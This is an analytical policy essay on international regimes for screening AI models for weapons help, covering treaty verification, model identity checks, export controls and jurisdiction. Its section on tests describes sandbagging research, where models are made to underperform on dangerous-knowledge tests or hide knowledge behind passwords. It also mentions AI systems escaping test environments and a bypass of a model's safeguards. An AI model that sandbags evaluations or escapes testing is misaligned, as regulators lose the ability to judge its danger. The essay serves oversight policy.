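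Inspectors would also have to decide how far to trust the files. Suppose a regulator has approved 20 models, two of which it should have rejected, and the inspectors re-test three at random. The chance that they miss both bad ones is 17/20 × 16/19, or about 72%. They would need to re-test 14 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks work well when a regulator makes thousands of decisions, but few countries would approve more than a handful of frontier models in a year. The organisation would do better to have a second institute re-test every model, which would mean testing models as well as inspecting files.

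The trade penalty is the part of the scheme most open to criticism, because it falls on a whole country. Suppose a country sells members €100 billion of goods a year, and a small AI company there with a turnover of €50 million releases a model that fails the test. Members would have to block goods such as car parts and medicines, hurting their own importers, over a company whose turnover is one two-thousandth of that trade. The company would probably guess that they wouldn't do it. It would also be hard to determine which goods depend on AI, since engineers everywhere use it to design products and write software. A ban on only AI services and chips would be more credible, and the organisation could give the country a deadline to correct its faults before the ban took effect.

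Military AI would stay outside the scheme, as the title suggests.

### A cap on training

All of these designs assume that companies will keep making more powerful models and that someone can tell afterwards which ones are dangerous. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, rejects this assumption. It expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, and in November 2025 it published a full draft of an international agreement to prevent its creation.

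The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. They would register and monitor clusters of AI chips as small as the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, and would prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes. If a country went ahead anyway, members could respond with measures ranging from economic sanctions to, as a last resort, disabling its computing facilities.

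MIRI has several reasons for thinking that tests on finished models come too late. A superintelligent system could do harm while its developer was still training or examining it, or thieves could steal its weights. It might recognise a test and behave well until the test was over. And since nobody can predict exactly which abilities will appear at a given scale, a developer could build a dangerous system before any test revealed the danger. The incidents that prompted the Call for Control, in which AI systems escaped their test environments, make the risk of harm during training or testing harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

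These arguments concern a system that pursues its own aims, and they apply less to the danger that screening is meant to address. A terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen is using it as a tool, and a tester can ask the same questions of a version without the usual refusals. Testing before release can prevent that kind of harm if the developer keeps the weights secure and waits for the result.

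In one respect, though, a cap is much easier to operate than any test, because an official only has to add up computing power and compare the total with a fixed number. A panel of chemists doesn't have to agree on how useful a model's answer was, and a company's lawyers have less to argue about.

The cap would not remove the risk that existing models help someone build weapons of mass destruction. MIRI wants people to keep the benefits of current AI, so existing models would mostly remain in use. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as able to give significant help with these weapons to someone with an undergraduate science degree. The cap would prevent more dangerous models from appearing, but it would leave Claude Opus 5.5 in use, and someone would still have to test its safeguards.

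Better methods would also make the cap less effective. If, for illustration, the computing power needed for the same ability halved each year, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that takes 1.6 × 10^25 operations today (2^4 = 16). This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. Members would therefore have to police what scientists work on, which is far more intrusive than inspecting a product before sale.

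MIRI acknowledges that its agreement would mean giving up useful AI, surrendering the American lead, burdening industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It also acknowledges that the agreement could give governments powers that an authoritarian might abuse. The institute thinks all this is better than a race to superintelligence. Readers who consider superintelligence remote will find these sacrifices absurd. No government is known to have endorsed the draft.

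Amodei disagrees with MIRI partly about timing. He accepts that the most powerful systems may soon be less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that could be used in a weapon, and that testing may then be too weak a response. He would prepare for that stage now but base regulation on the dangers that have already appeared.

### The designs compared

Certification comes closest to providing the full sequence of a duty, a test, a decision and a penalty that reaches across borders. Its main weakness is the size of the penalty. Amodei's coalition has a more usable one, which is withholding chips. The two proposals would combine reasonably well if countries had to enforce a testing law to receive chips. They would still need an agreed test for weapons help, with a pass mark. The common framework promised in Paris could supply the test, since its signatories include the British government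 and two of the leading American developers, but they have not committed to setting a pass mark.

High-yield explosives do not appear in any of the designs. The table's entries for certification assume that the organisation adopts the weapons standard sketched above, which Trager and colleagues did not propose.

| Design | Members | Weapons and models covered | Tester | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
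| Coalition of democracies (Amodei, 2026) | Democracies first, then others that meet the standards | Biological weapons; models above a computing threshold | Government agency or authorised private body | Each member's government | Blocked release at home; chips denied to adversaries, whether or not they test |
| UN institution (Call for Control, 2026) | All UN members | No weapon named; frontier models | Independent evaluators | Left open; states meet when a model crosses a threshold | None stated |
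| Paris Call (2026) | Nine states and nine companies, open to more | CBRN; frontier models | Developers and independent evaluators | National authorities | None |
| Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues, 2023) | Any state that meets the standard | CBRN; civilian models above a computing threshold | National regulator, with international inspectors checking its work | National regulator for models; the organisation for countries | Loss of certificate, then import bans and possibly a ban on chip exports |
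| Cap on training (MIRI, 2025) | Coalition led by the United States and China | No specific weapon; any training run above 10^24 operations | No test of finished models; monitors check chips and training | The cap, fixed in advance | Economic sanctions, rising to the disabling of computing facilities |

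## How would members check one another's compliance?

Each member would need to know that the others make their developers take the screening tests and act on the results. Experience with weapons treaties suggests that inspectors can catch a state cheating, but that catching it often changes little. Engineers have built prototypes of several tools for checking AI models, but there is no public record of one government using them to check another's developers.

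### How the weapons treaties do it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the oldest inspectorate. States without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declaration with measurements, samples, cameras and seals. The agency cannot punish anyone; its 35-member board can only refer a state to the UN Security Council, which may impose sanctions or authorise force (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

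In 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's samples suggested that it had separated more, and North Korea refused to let inspectors see two suspected waste sites. The IAEA's board reported the country to the UN Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States then froze the programme for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, 13 years after the inspectors had found the problem.

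The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), stronger powers. Members declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and inspectors routinely visit the declared sites. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of another at about 12 hours' notice. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a vote by three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council (31 members) can stop the inspection. I know of no case in which a member has used this power, so it appears to be untested.

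Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared, but the OPCW later found that Syrian forces had kept using chemical weapons. Members suspended Syria's rights in the organisation in April 2021. Wasil and colleagues describe the case as largely unresolved in 2024, partly because Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council. The situation changed substantially that December, when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad and the new government promised to cooperate.

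The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, only a support office, which had three full-time staff when Wasil and colleagues wrote. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks. Wasil and colleagues call these reports a requirement, while Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls them voluntary. A state that sends nothing faces no penalty. CBW Events (2025), a series of reports on the convention's meetings by Richard Guthrie, counted 117 reports for 2025 by that December, a record for the sixth year running, but more than a third of the members had still not reported.

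The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. Its Biopreparat programme employed over 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991 and produced anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. The West learned the programme's true extent only from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

| | Duty | Declaration | Inspection | Response to a breach | Failure |
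|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Most members may not acquire nuclear weapons | Nuclear material and facilities | IAEA inspectors | Report to the Security Council | North Korea: detected, but not stopped |
| Chemical (Chemical Weapons Convention) | No development, stockpiling or use | Stockpiles and relevant industry | OPCW inspectors, including at short notice | Suspension of rights; referral to the Security Council | Syria: detected, but shielded by a veto |
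| Biological (Biological Weapons Convention) | No development or stockpiling | Annual reports, without a penalty for silence | None | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Soviet Union: hidden until insiders defected |

Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement needs strong verification, and the biological case supports that conclusion. The other two cases show that it also needs a response that one powerful state cannot block. A powerful state can also abandon an agreement while the other side is complying, as the United States did in 2018 when it left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and reimposed sanctions while the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance.

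Screening would be easier to verify than the Biological Weapons Convention in one respect. Fluegel reports that some experts increasingly believe true verification of the convention may be impossible, because the same equipment and processes make medicines and weapons, so an inspector has to judge what a laboratory is for. A screening inspector would instead check whether the developer ran the agreed test and complied with the result. But AI models are harder to track than plutonium, which leaves traces that a laboratory can measure. A model is a file that someone can copy in minutes without leaving anything for an inspector to find.

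### Does Resolution 1540 already cover AI?

Security Council Resolution 1540 binds every UN member, including states outside the three treaties. Members may not support non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring or using these weapons, or from assisting or financing others who do. They must also control "related materials", including at their borders. The resolution does not cover radiological weapons or explosives.

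A lawyer could therefore argue that states must already control AI help with these weapons. The resolution's definition of related materials includes technology that someone could use to design or produce them. A model that can guide a science graduate through producing a pathogen seems to fit that definition, and a government that lets a company sell such a model to anyone without safeguards hardly has effective controls.

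The rest of the definition undermines this argument, because it includes only items that are on a state's own control list or covered by relevant treaties and multilateral arrangements. None of the three weapons treaties lists AI models. A US rule added the weights of the largest closed models to the country's export control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

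The ban on assistance would apply to a developer who knowingly helped a terrorist, but most criminal law would not treat a company as an accomplice merely because a stranger misused its chatbot. The resolution also lets each state decide which controls are appropriate, and it does not mention testing. It is better read as requiring states to punish a person who builds a weapon with a model's help, but not to screen the model.

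A government could strengthen the argument by putting dangerous models on its own control list, which would bring them within the definition without a new treaty. But the resolution's system for checking compliance is weak. A committee of the Council's 15 members collects national reports and arranges assistance, and it has no inspectors or power to punish. Wuchte found the committee reluctant even to discuss AI.

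### Trump's offer to verify the biological weapons ban

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He proposed using AI to look for biological weapons, not checking AI models for dangerous abilities. Still, an inspectorate for the convention would have been a natural place for governments to share biological tests of AI.

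The offer was surprising because the United States had blocked the last serious attempt in 2001, when it rejected a draft verification agreement after years of negotiation. American officials feared that inspectors would expose companies' secrets and that a cheat could hide work at sites it did not have to declare. Russia called Trump's proposal "brilliant". Fluegel thought diplomats should treat it as a political opening and worry less about whether the technology would work, but he noted in early December that nothing had followed.

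The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post on what followed the speech, found no plan, concept note or working paper behind it. On 15 December American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), said the event would discuss verification, but it also listed the question "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench, he did not raise verification measures until his final paragraph and did not connect them to AI.

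A working group set up in 2022 by the members of the Biological Weapons Convention has been negotiating ways to strengthen it. By February 2026 there was a clear consensus that the 2027 review conference should create another group on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events (2026). *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that in August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions. The United States would not have questioned those words if it were preparing to launch a binding system.

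According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), the August session ended with 93.5% of the draft report agreed at least informally, including nearly all of the passage on what verification talks might cover. That figure overstates the progress, because states can go back on every agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists controls on transfers of materials and technology as one of the deepest disputes. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process "risks imploding" without a deal.

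The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026, and the members' annual meeting the following week was due to set dates for the review conference. Even if the group succeeded completely, members would have a new forum for discussing verification but no inspectors. The group's chair warned in August that if the 2027 conference only starts new processes, members may have to wait until the next one, in 2032, to put the results into effect.

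There is also disagreement about what inspectors should look for. An expert group argues in the International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) that the traditional methods of listing pathogens and visiting facilities are increasingly inadequate now that biotechnology and AI have changed the threat. Governments that want to check AI screening would do better to build their own system than to wait for the Convention's.

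### Is the tested model the one in use?

Suppose an AI institute passes a model in March and the developer puts a model of the same name on sale in April. Other members need to know that the model on sale is the one that passed.

The simplest remedy is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different code. The institute records the hash when it tests the model, and an inspector later calculates the hash of the file on the developer's servers. If the two codes match, the weights are the same, and the inspector doesn't need to take a copy away. Software companies routinely use hashes to check that files are intact.

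A hash covers only the model file, though. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, for example, would have the same hash despite their different filters, so a certificate would also need to record the filters and their settings. Developers also compress models to run them more cheaply, which changes the hash, so each compressed version would need its own entry and at least a short test.

The inspector must also know that the file on the server is the one answering customers. Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running. Apple already uses this method for its cloud AI service. An iPhone sends requests only to servers that prove they are running software on a public list. The same approach could work for certified models, but AI institutes have not announced that they use it.

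Inspectors could also buy access like ordinary customers and compare the answers with those of the tested model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin tried this on companies that sell access to Meta's open-weight Llama models. Answers from 11 of 31 services differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The cause could be harmless, such as compression, but the study shows that outsiders can detect a switched model without entering a data centre.

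The inspectors would need to send enough queries to catch a developer that only occasionally switched to an untested model. If the developer sent one query in 100 to that model, 300 randomly timed queries would have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Recognising the model from a single odd answer would be much harder, so in practice the inspectors would need thousands of queries.

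### Sharing a test without sharing its secrets

A sealed test would hide the developer's weights from foreign officials and the government's weapons questions from the developer. The developer and the government would load the encrypted model and questions onto a machine that neither could open while it ran, and the machine would output only the score.

The non-profit OpenMined has tried a small version with Anthropic and the UK institute, using an old public model and harmless questions in place of the secret ones. The trial shows that the method can work, but a frontier model is far larger than the one tested. Members would also have to trust the machine that runs the test. American companies design most of the suitable chips, so a Chinese official might reasonably worry that someone else could read the questions.

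If a test is sealed, the other members cannot see whether its questions are any good, so a government could write easy ones to protect its own leading developer. One solution would be to run the same questions on two comparison models, a weak one and one that weapons experts had trained to be dangerous. If both got similar scores, every member would know, without having read the test, that it was useless. This comparison would not catch a government that had secretly given its developer the questions in advance.

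Joint inspection teams could deal with some of these suspicions. For biology and chemistry, security-cleared experts from several members could read the questions at the host's laboratory, watch the test and take home only an agreed summary. The American and British tests of 2024 come closest to this, although the two institutes worked separately and already trusted each other.

Tests of AI systems on nuclear weapons would need stricter limits on what inspectors can see, and Britain and Norway have already practised a similar kind of inspection. From 2007 they worked on how inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons could confirm that a warhead had been dismantled without learning how it was built. They developed equipment that measures a sealed object and shows only whether it passes. In an AI test, Norwegian inspectors could likewise check that the questions were fixed beforehand,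 that the right model answered them and that the graders did not know whose model it was, but they would still have to trust that the answer key was correct.

The members would also have to replace the questions often, because questions soon become too easy for newer models and are worthless once leaked. How quickly members could agree on new ones would depend partly on their voting rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which states coordinate controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology, decides everything by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates to the control lists. The OPCW's council decides most matters by a two-thirds majority, which would suit a test that needs new questions every few months.

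### Finding undeclared models

All these checks depend on someone declaring the model. A developer could avoid them by training a model in secret, or by declaring a weaker model and keeping the stronger one for favoured customers.

The usual proposal for checking compliance is to monitor computing power, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. A training run at the EU's threshold uses 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run would take about 290,000 chip-days, or 100 days on 2,900 chips. With cooling and other equipment, these chips might draw 4 megawatts, a small share of the power that a large data centre uses.

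Satellites and electricity records could therefore help inspectors find the largest sites, but would not reveal a run of this size inside an ordinary data centre. To find one, inspectors would need chip sales records, operators' logs and visits to the buildings. START I, a 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, went further than visits by letting each side keep inspectors at certain missile factories around the clock to check every vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Inspectors could also be stationed at a data centre, but they would need to know what its chips were computing, which they could not learn by watching the gate.

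Wasil and colleagues suggest that chips might eventually help check compliance by alerting an international authority to unauthorised code or unusual network connections. No international body runs such a system. Nvidia has built optional software that can show roughly where a customer's chips are. This is useful for catching smugglers, but it does not show what the chips are training.

The United States has tried compulsory declarations at home. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower biological threshold was sensible, because a specialised model can be dangerous at a size well below the general threshold. But runs that small are hard to monitor, since 29 chips running at the same speed could complete 10^23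 operations in 100 days, and adapting an existing model could take even less computation.

Insiders may be more useful than satellites for finding runs this small. Defectors exposed Biopreparat, and an Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, before IAEA inspectors confirmed it. An engineer at an AI company would know if managers had hidden a model or swapped it after a test.

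California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Both help people who report to authorities at home. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a model that their own government wanted to hide might be prosecuted for revealing secrets. An international agreement would need to give members' citizens a right to contact the inspectors and a place to go if their own government retaliated, which no AI agreement does yet.

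### When a model behaves differently under test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it ended. A developer could similarly train a model to recognise a screening test and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call "sandbagging". A sufficiently capable model might also learn to do this without anyone intending it.

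Developers can already make a model hide dangerous knowledge during testing. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and the models' scores on those questions fell while their general performance held up. They also trained models to hide specific knowledge unless the user supplied a password, so a tester without it would have recorded a misleadingly low score.

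Detecting whether a model is deliberately underperforming on a test is difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated weaker ones. Examining the models' internal workings was more promising but produced false alarms.

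Further training was the best remedy for sandbagging. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance. But it sometimes also improved models that had not been sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been.

That ambiguity is tolerable in weapons screening, because a regulator mainly needs to know how much help a model could give, whatever the reason for its first score. The score after training is a reasonable upper estimate of that help, although it may overstate the danger from a model whose customers cannot retrain it.

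The developer would have to let inspectors retrain a copy of the model, or retrain one while they watched. The developer would then have to delete the retrained copy, because it might be more dangerous than the original. Voluntary testers have sometimes received models without the usual refusals, but an inspectorate would need a right to this deeper access. It should also keep checking models after release, just as researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by testing its cars on the road.

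## Can a state enforce the rule on a foreign developer?

A state can pass a testing law that applies to every developer in the world, but its officials can seize servers, freeze accounts and arrest people only on its own territory. To make a foreign developer take a test, the state must control something the developer needs, such as customers, chips or money held in the state's banks, or get help from the developer's home government. The United States controls more of these things than any other country. In 2026 it used export law against one American developer's models and against foreign data centres that rent out advanced chips, but neither action was taken because a model had failed a weapons test.

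### One model and four countries

Suppose a company based in country C trains a model on rented chips in country A and runs it on rented servers in country B. A man in country D buys a subscription online, and the model helps him grow a dangerous pathogen. The company never tested whether the model would help with weapons.

International law accepts several grounds for applying a state's law to a foreign developer. The most basic is territory, which covers what people do inside the country. A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to extend their criminal bans to what their nationals do abroad. Some states also claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that has serious effects at home. American and European competition authorities, for instance, fine foreign companies for price-fixing agreements made abroad.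 A state can also set conditions for selling to people on its territory, and foreign companies must accept them to sell there.

These grounds determine whose law applies, and several states' laws can apply to the same act. Enforcement is much more restricted. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. D's law can therefore impose a fine on the company in C, but D's police may not go there to collect it without C's permission.

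The table shows what each country could order if it had passed a law for the purpose.

| Country | Ground | Possible orders | Where they stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the company trained the model | Territory | Make the data centre say who is renting its chips, or halt the training | The company copies the finished weights to another country |
| B, where the model runs | Territory | Make the host switch off the servers or hand over records | The company rents servers elsewhere |
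| C, where the company is based | Nationality and territory | Make the company test the model or withdraw it worldwide; prosecute its managers | C's government may not want to act |
| D, where the man misuses it | Territory, effects and market access | Arrest the man; make a test a condition of sale; fine the company; block its service | The company has no staff or property in D |

C has the most power over the company but perhaps the least reason to use it, because C gets the jobs and taxes while the pathogen is in D. D has the strongest reason to act, but its criminal law becomes useful only once the man has started work on his weapon. A has more leverage than it appears to, because few countries have enough advanced chips to train a frontier model and the company would struggle to replace it. The company could replace B much more easily, since running a finished model for a modest number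 of customers takes far fewer chips.

### The EU as country D

If D is Germany, the company has to comply with the EU's AI Act. The act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Article 2, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*). If the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the company must also carry out the testing described earlier.

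The company might instead have refused European customers, and the man might have disguised his location. The company could then argue that it had never placed the model on the EU market. Another part of Article 2 covers foreign providers of AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, when people in the EU use the systems' output. That part does not extend the duty to test for CBRN risk, which applies to providers of models. The law firm Freshfields points out that the act's duties for importers and distributors also apply only to AI systems, so they would not bind a local reseller of the model.

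Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* says a foreign provider must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the provider breaks the rules, the representative must resign and inform the AI Office, according to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This gives officials an early warning but removes their only contact in the EU as the dispute begins. The act fines the provider, not the representative, and a company that intended to ignore the testing rules might not appoint one at all.

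The act exempts military and national security AI only if it is sold exclusively for those purposes, so C could not exempt a public chatbot by declaring it important to national security. But C could forbid the company to answer the Commission. China's Data Security Law already bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval.

If a foreign developer has no staff or assets in the EU and ignores the Commission's letters, the Commission can still buy access to the model and have it tested. It can also fine the developer and order it to withdraw the model, but courts outside the EU do not usually enforce foreign regulatory fines. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in the EU, about €90 million in total. Clearview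 denies that European law applies to it and is not known to have paid.

Officials would have more success with the companies that connect the developer to its customers. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. By the time the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. EU product-safety law lets officials, as a last resort, make internet companies restrict access to a website that poses a serious risk. The AI Office could probably use that power against a chatbot whose maker also built the underlying model, though it is not known to have tried.

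Blocking a service works well against casual users, but anyone with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, can get round it. Someone patient enough to grow a pathogen would probably use one. A block is therefore useful mainly because it deprives the developer of revenue. If testing and safeguards cost €10 million a year, a company that makes €200 million a year in profit from the EU will pay for them, but one that makes €2 million will leave, and determined Europeans will still be able to use its model. The EU's other researchers and businesses will lose a product that people elsewhere can still use.

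### Export controls on weights

Under export controls, a government requires suppliers to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad, and it can refuse the licence. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the items it controls as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS would normally approve exports to a favoured group of countries and refuse exports to all others.

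The rule also applied to weights that foreigners produced abroad using chips subject to American export law. If the data centre in A used Nvidia's best chips and the model was large enough, the company in C would have needed American permission to copy its own weights from A to B, even if A, B and C were all outside the United States. Companies based in the favoured countries were exempt.

The press release announcing the rule mentioned chemical and biological weapons among the dangers, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. But whether a company needed a licence depended on the destination and the computing power used to train the model, not on what the model could do. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published one. A company could also train a published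 model further without a licence, unless it used more than 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations. Training a general model to specialise in virology would probably take a tiny fraction of that.

The rule also would not have stopped the man in D, who received answers but never possessed the weights. A weights control therefore mainly protects against foreign governments and companies that want the whole model. They can evade it by stealing the file or persuading an employee to copy it, and customs officers have no physical shipment to inspect.

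Nobody knows how well the rule would have worked, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), criticized the rule for downgrading dozens of countries "to second-tier status". The weights control nevertheless remained in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

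### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and restricted the use of two models. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, while a smaller group could use Claude Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

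The order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Reuters, which saw a copy, reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable's safeguards against finding software flaws. It replied that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could also find them. The dispute was therefore about hacking, and neither account mentions weapons of mass destruction.

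Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. The second, from the department's own regulations, lets BIS tell a company that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

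Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted that these powers extended that far. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that giving someone remote access to software is not an export if the software does not move. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which implies that lawmakers thought BIS could not yet do so. The regulation on military intelligence is also limited to specific countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but no court is known to have ruled on its legality.

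Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, citing "significant progress" in daily talks with the company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

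The government showed its power over the developer by getting both models offline within hours, faster than any regulator could have under the EU's rules. But the action set a poor precedent for screening. Reuters' source close to the company said that officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, so Anthropic could not have known what standard it had failed. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

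A case about weapons might have a firmer legal basis. The Commerce Department regularly sends private letters that require licences for exports to particular customers who may be developing weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Such letters work for a suspicious laboratory buying equipment, but they would not have covered the man in D, who was unknown until his arrest. To be sure of stopping him, the department would have to restrict every foreign customer again, and an American with the same plan could still lawfully keep his subscription.

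The order worked because Anthropic is an American company. Lutnick could send the same letter to the company in C, but it would have no reason to obey unless it needed something from the United States. Allies got no warning and had no say in the order. They lost a model their hospitals and security teams might have been using, because of a risk that Lutnick attributed to their adversaries.

### Chips and rented computing

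Many foreign developers need AI chips that are subject to US export law, as most of the best ones are. Chinese companies that could not buy these chips were renting them in Southeast Asian data centres (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). BIS released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide certain customers with computing power above a set threshold. These customers are companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch.

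That limit is low enough to obstruct frontier training, because at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 750 chips need about 386 days for a run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. But they need less than four days for a run of 10^23, the reporting level for biological models in President Biden's order. A restricted company could therefore still rent, without a licence, enough computing power to train the kind of small specialist model that matters most for biological weapons.

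The rule applies to anyone who possesses the chips, including a data centre that had no part in importing them. In the four-country case, if C is China, the data centres in A and B need American licences to give the company more than the threshold amount. The rule treats a later change of use as a new transfer, so it can cover chips installed in A years ago (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). It also covers a middleman who rents the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

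If C is India or Switzerland, none of this stops the company, even if its model has failed every available biological test. The rule depends on where the customer is based, so a Chinese developer with excellent safeguards is worse off than a reckless Swiss one. American chip policy comes closest to addressing weapons in a May 2025 statement, summarised in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). The statement warned that training models for Chinese companies could support weapons of mass destruction, and that foreign firms doing so might be added to the Entity List, which cuts companies off from controlled American goods. A coalition could penalise developers that avoid testing if it made chip licences conditional on the customer's test results.

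Restricted companies can try to evade the controls by hiding who owns them, dividing their work among unconnected data centres, smuggling chips or using chips made in China. Even a very large diversion can be hard to prove. Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and faced allegations of diverting some to China, which it denies. The new rule is meant to shift the burden by having BIS presume that the supplier knows of a violation if a data centre will not say who its customers are, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Commerce Department also says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

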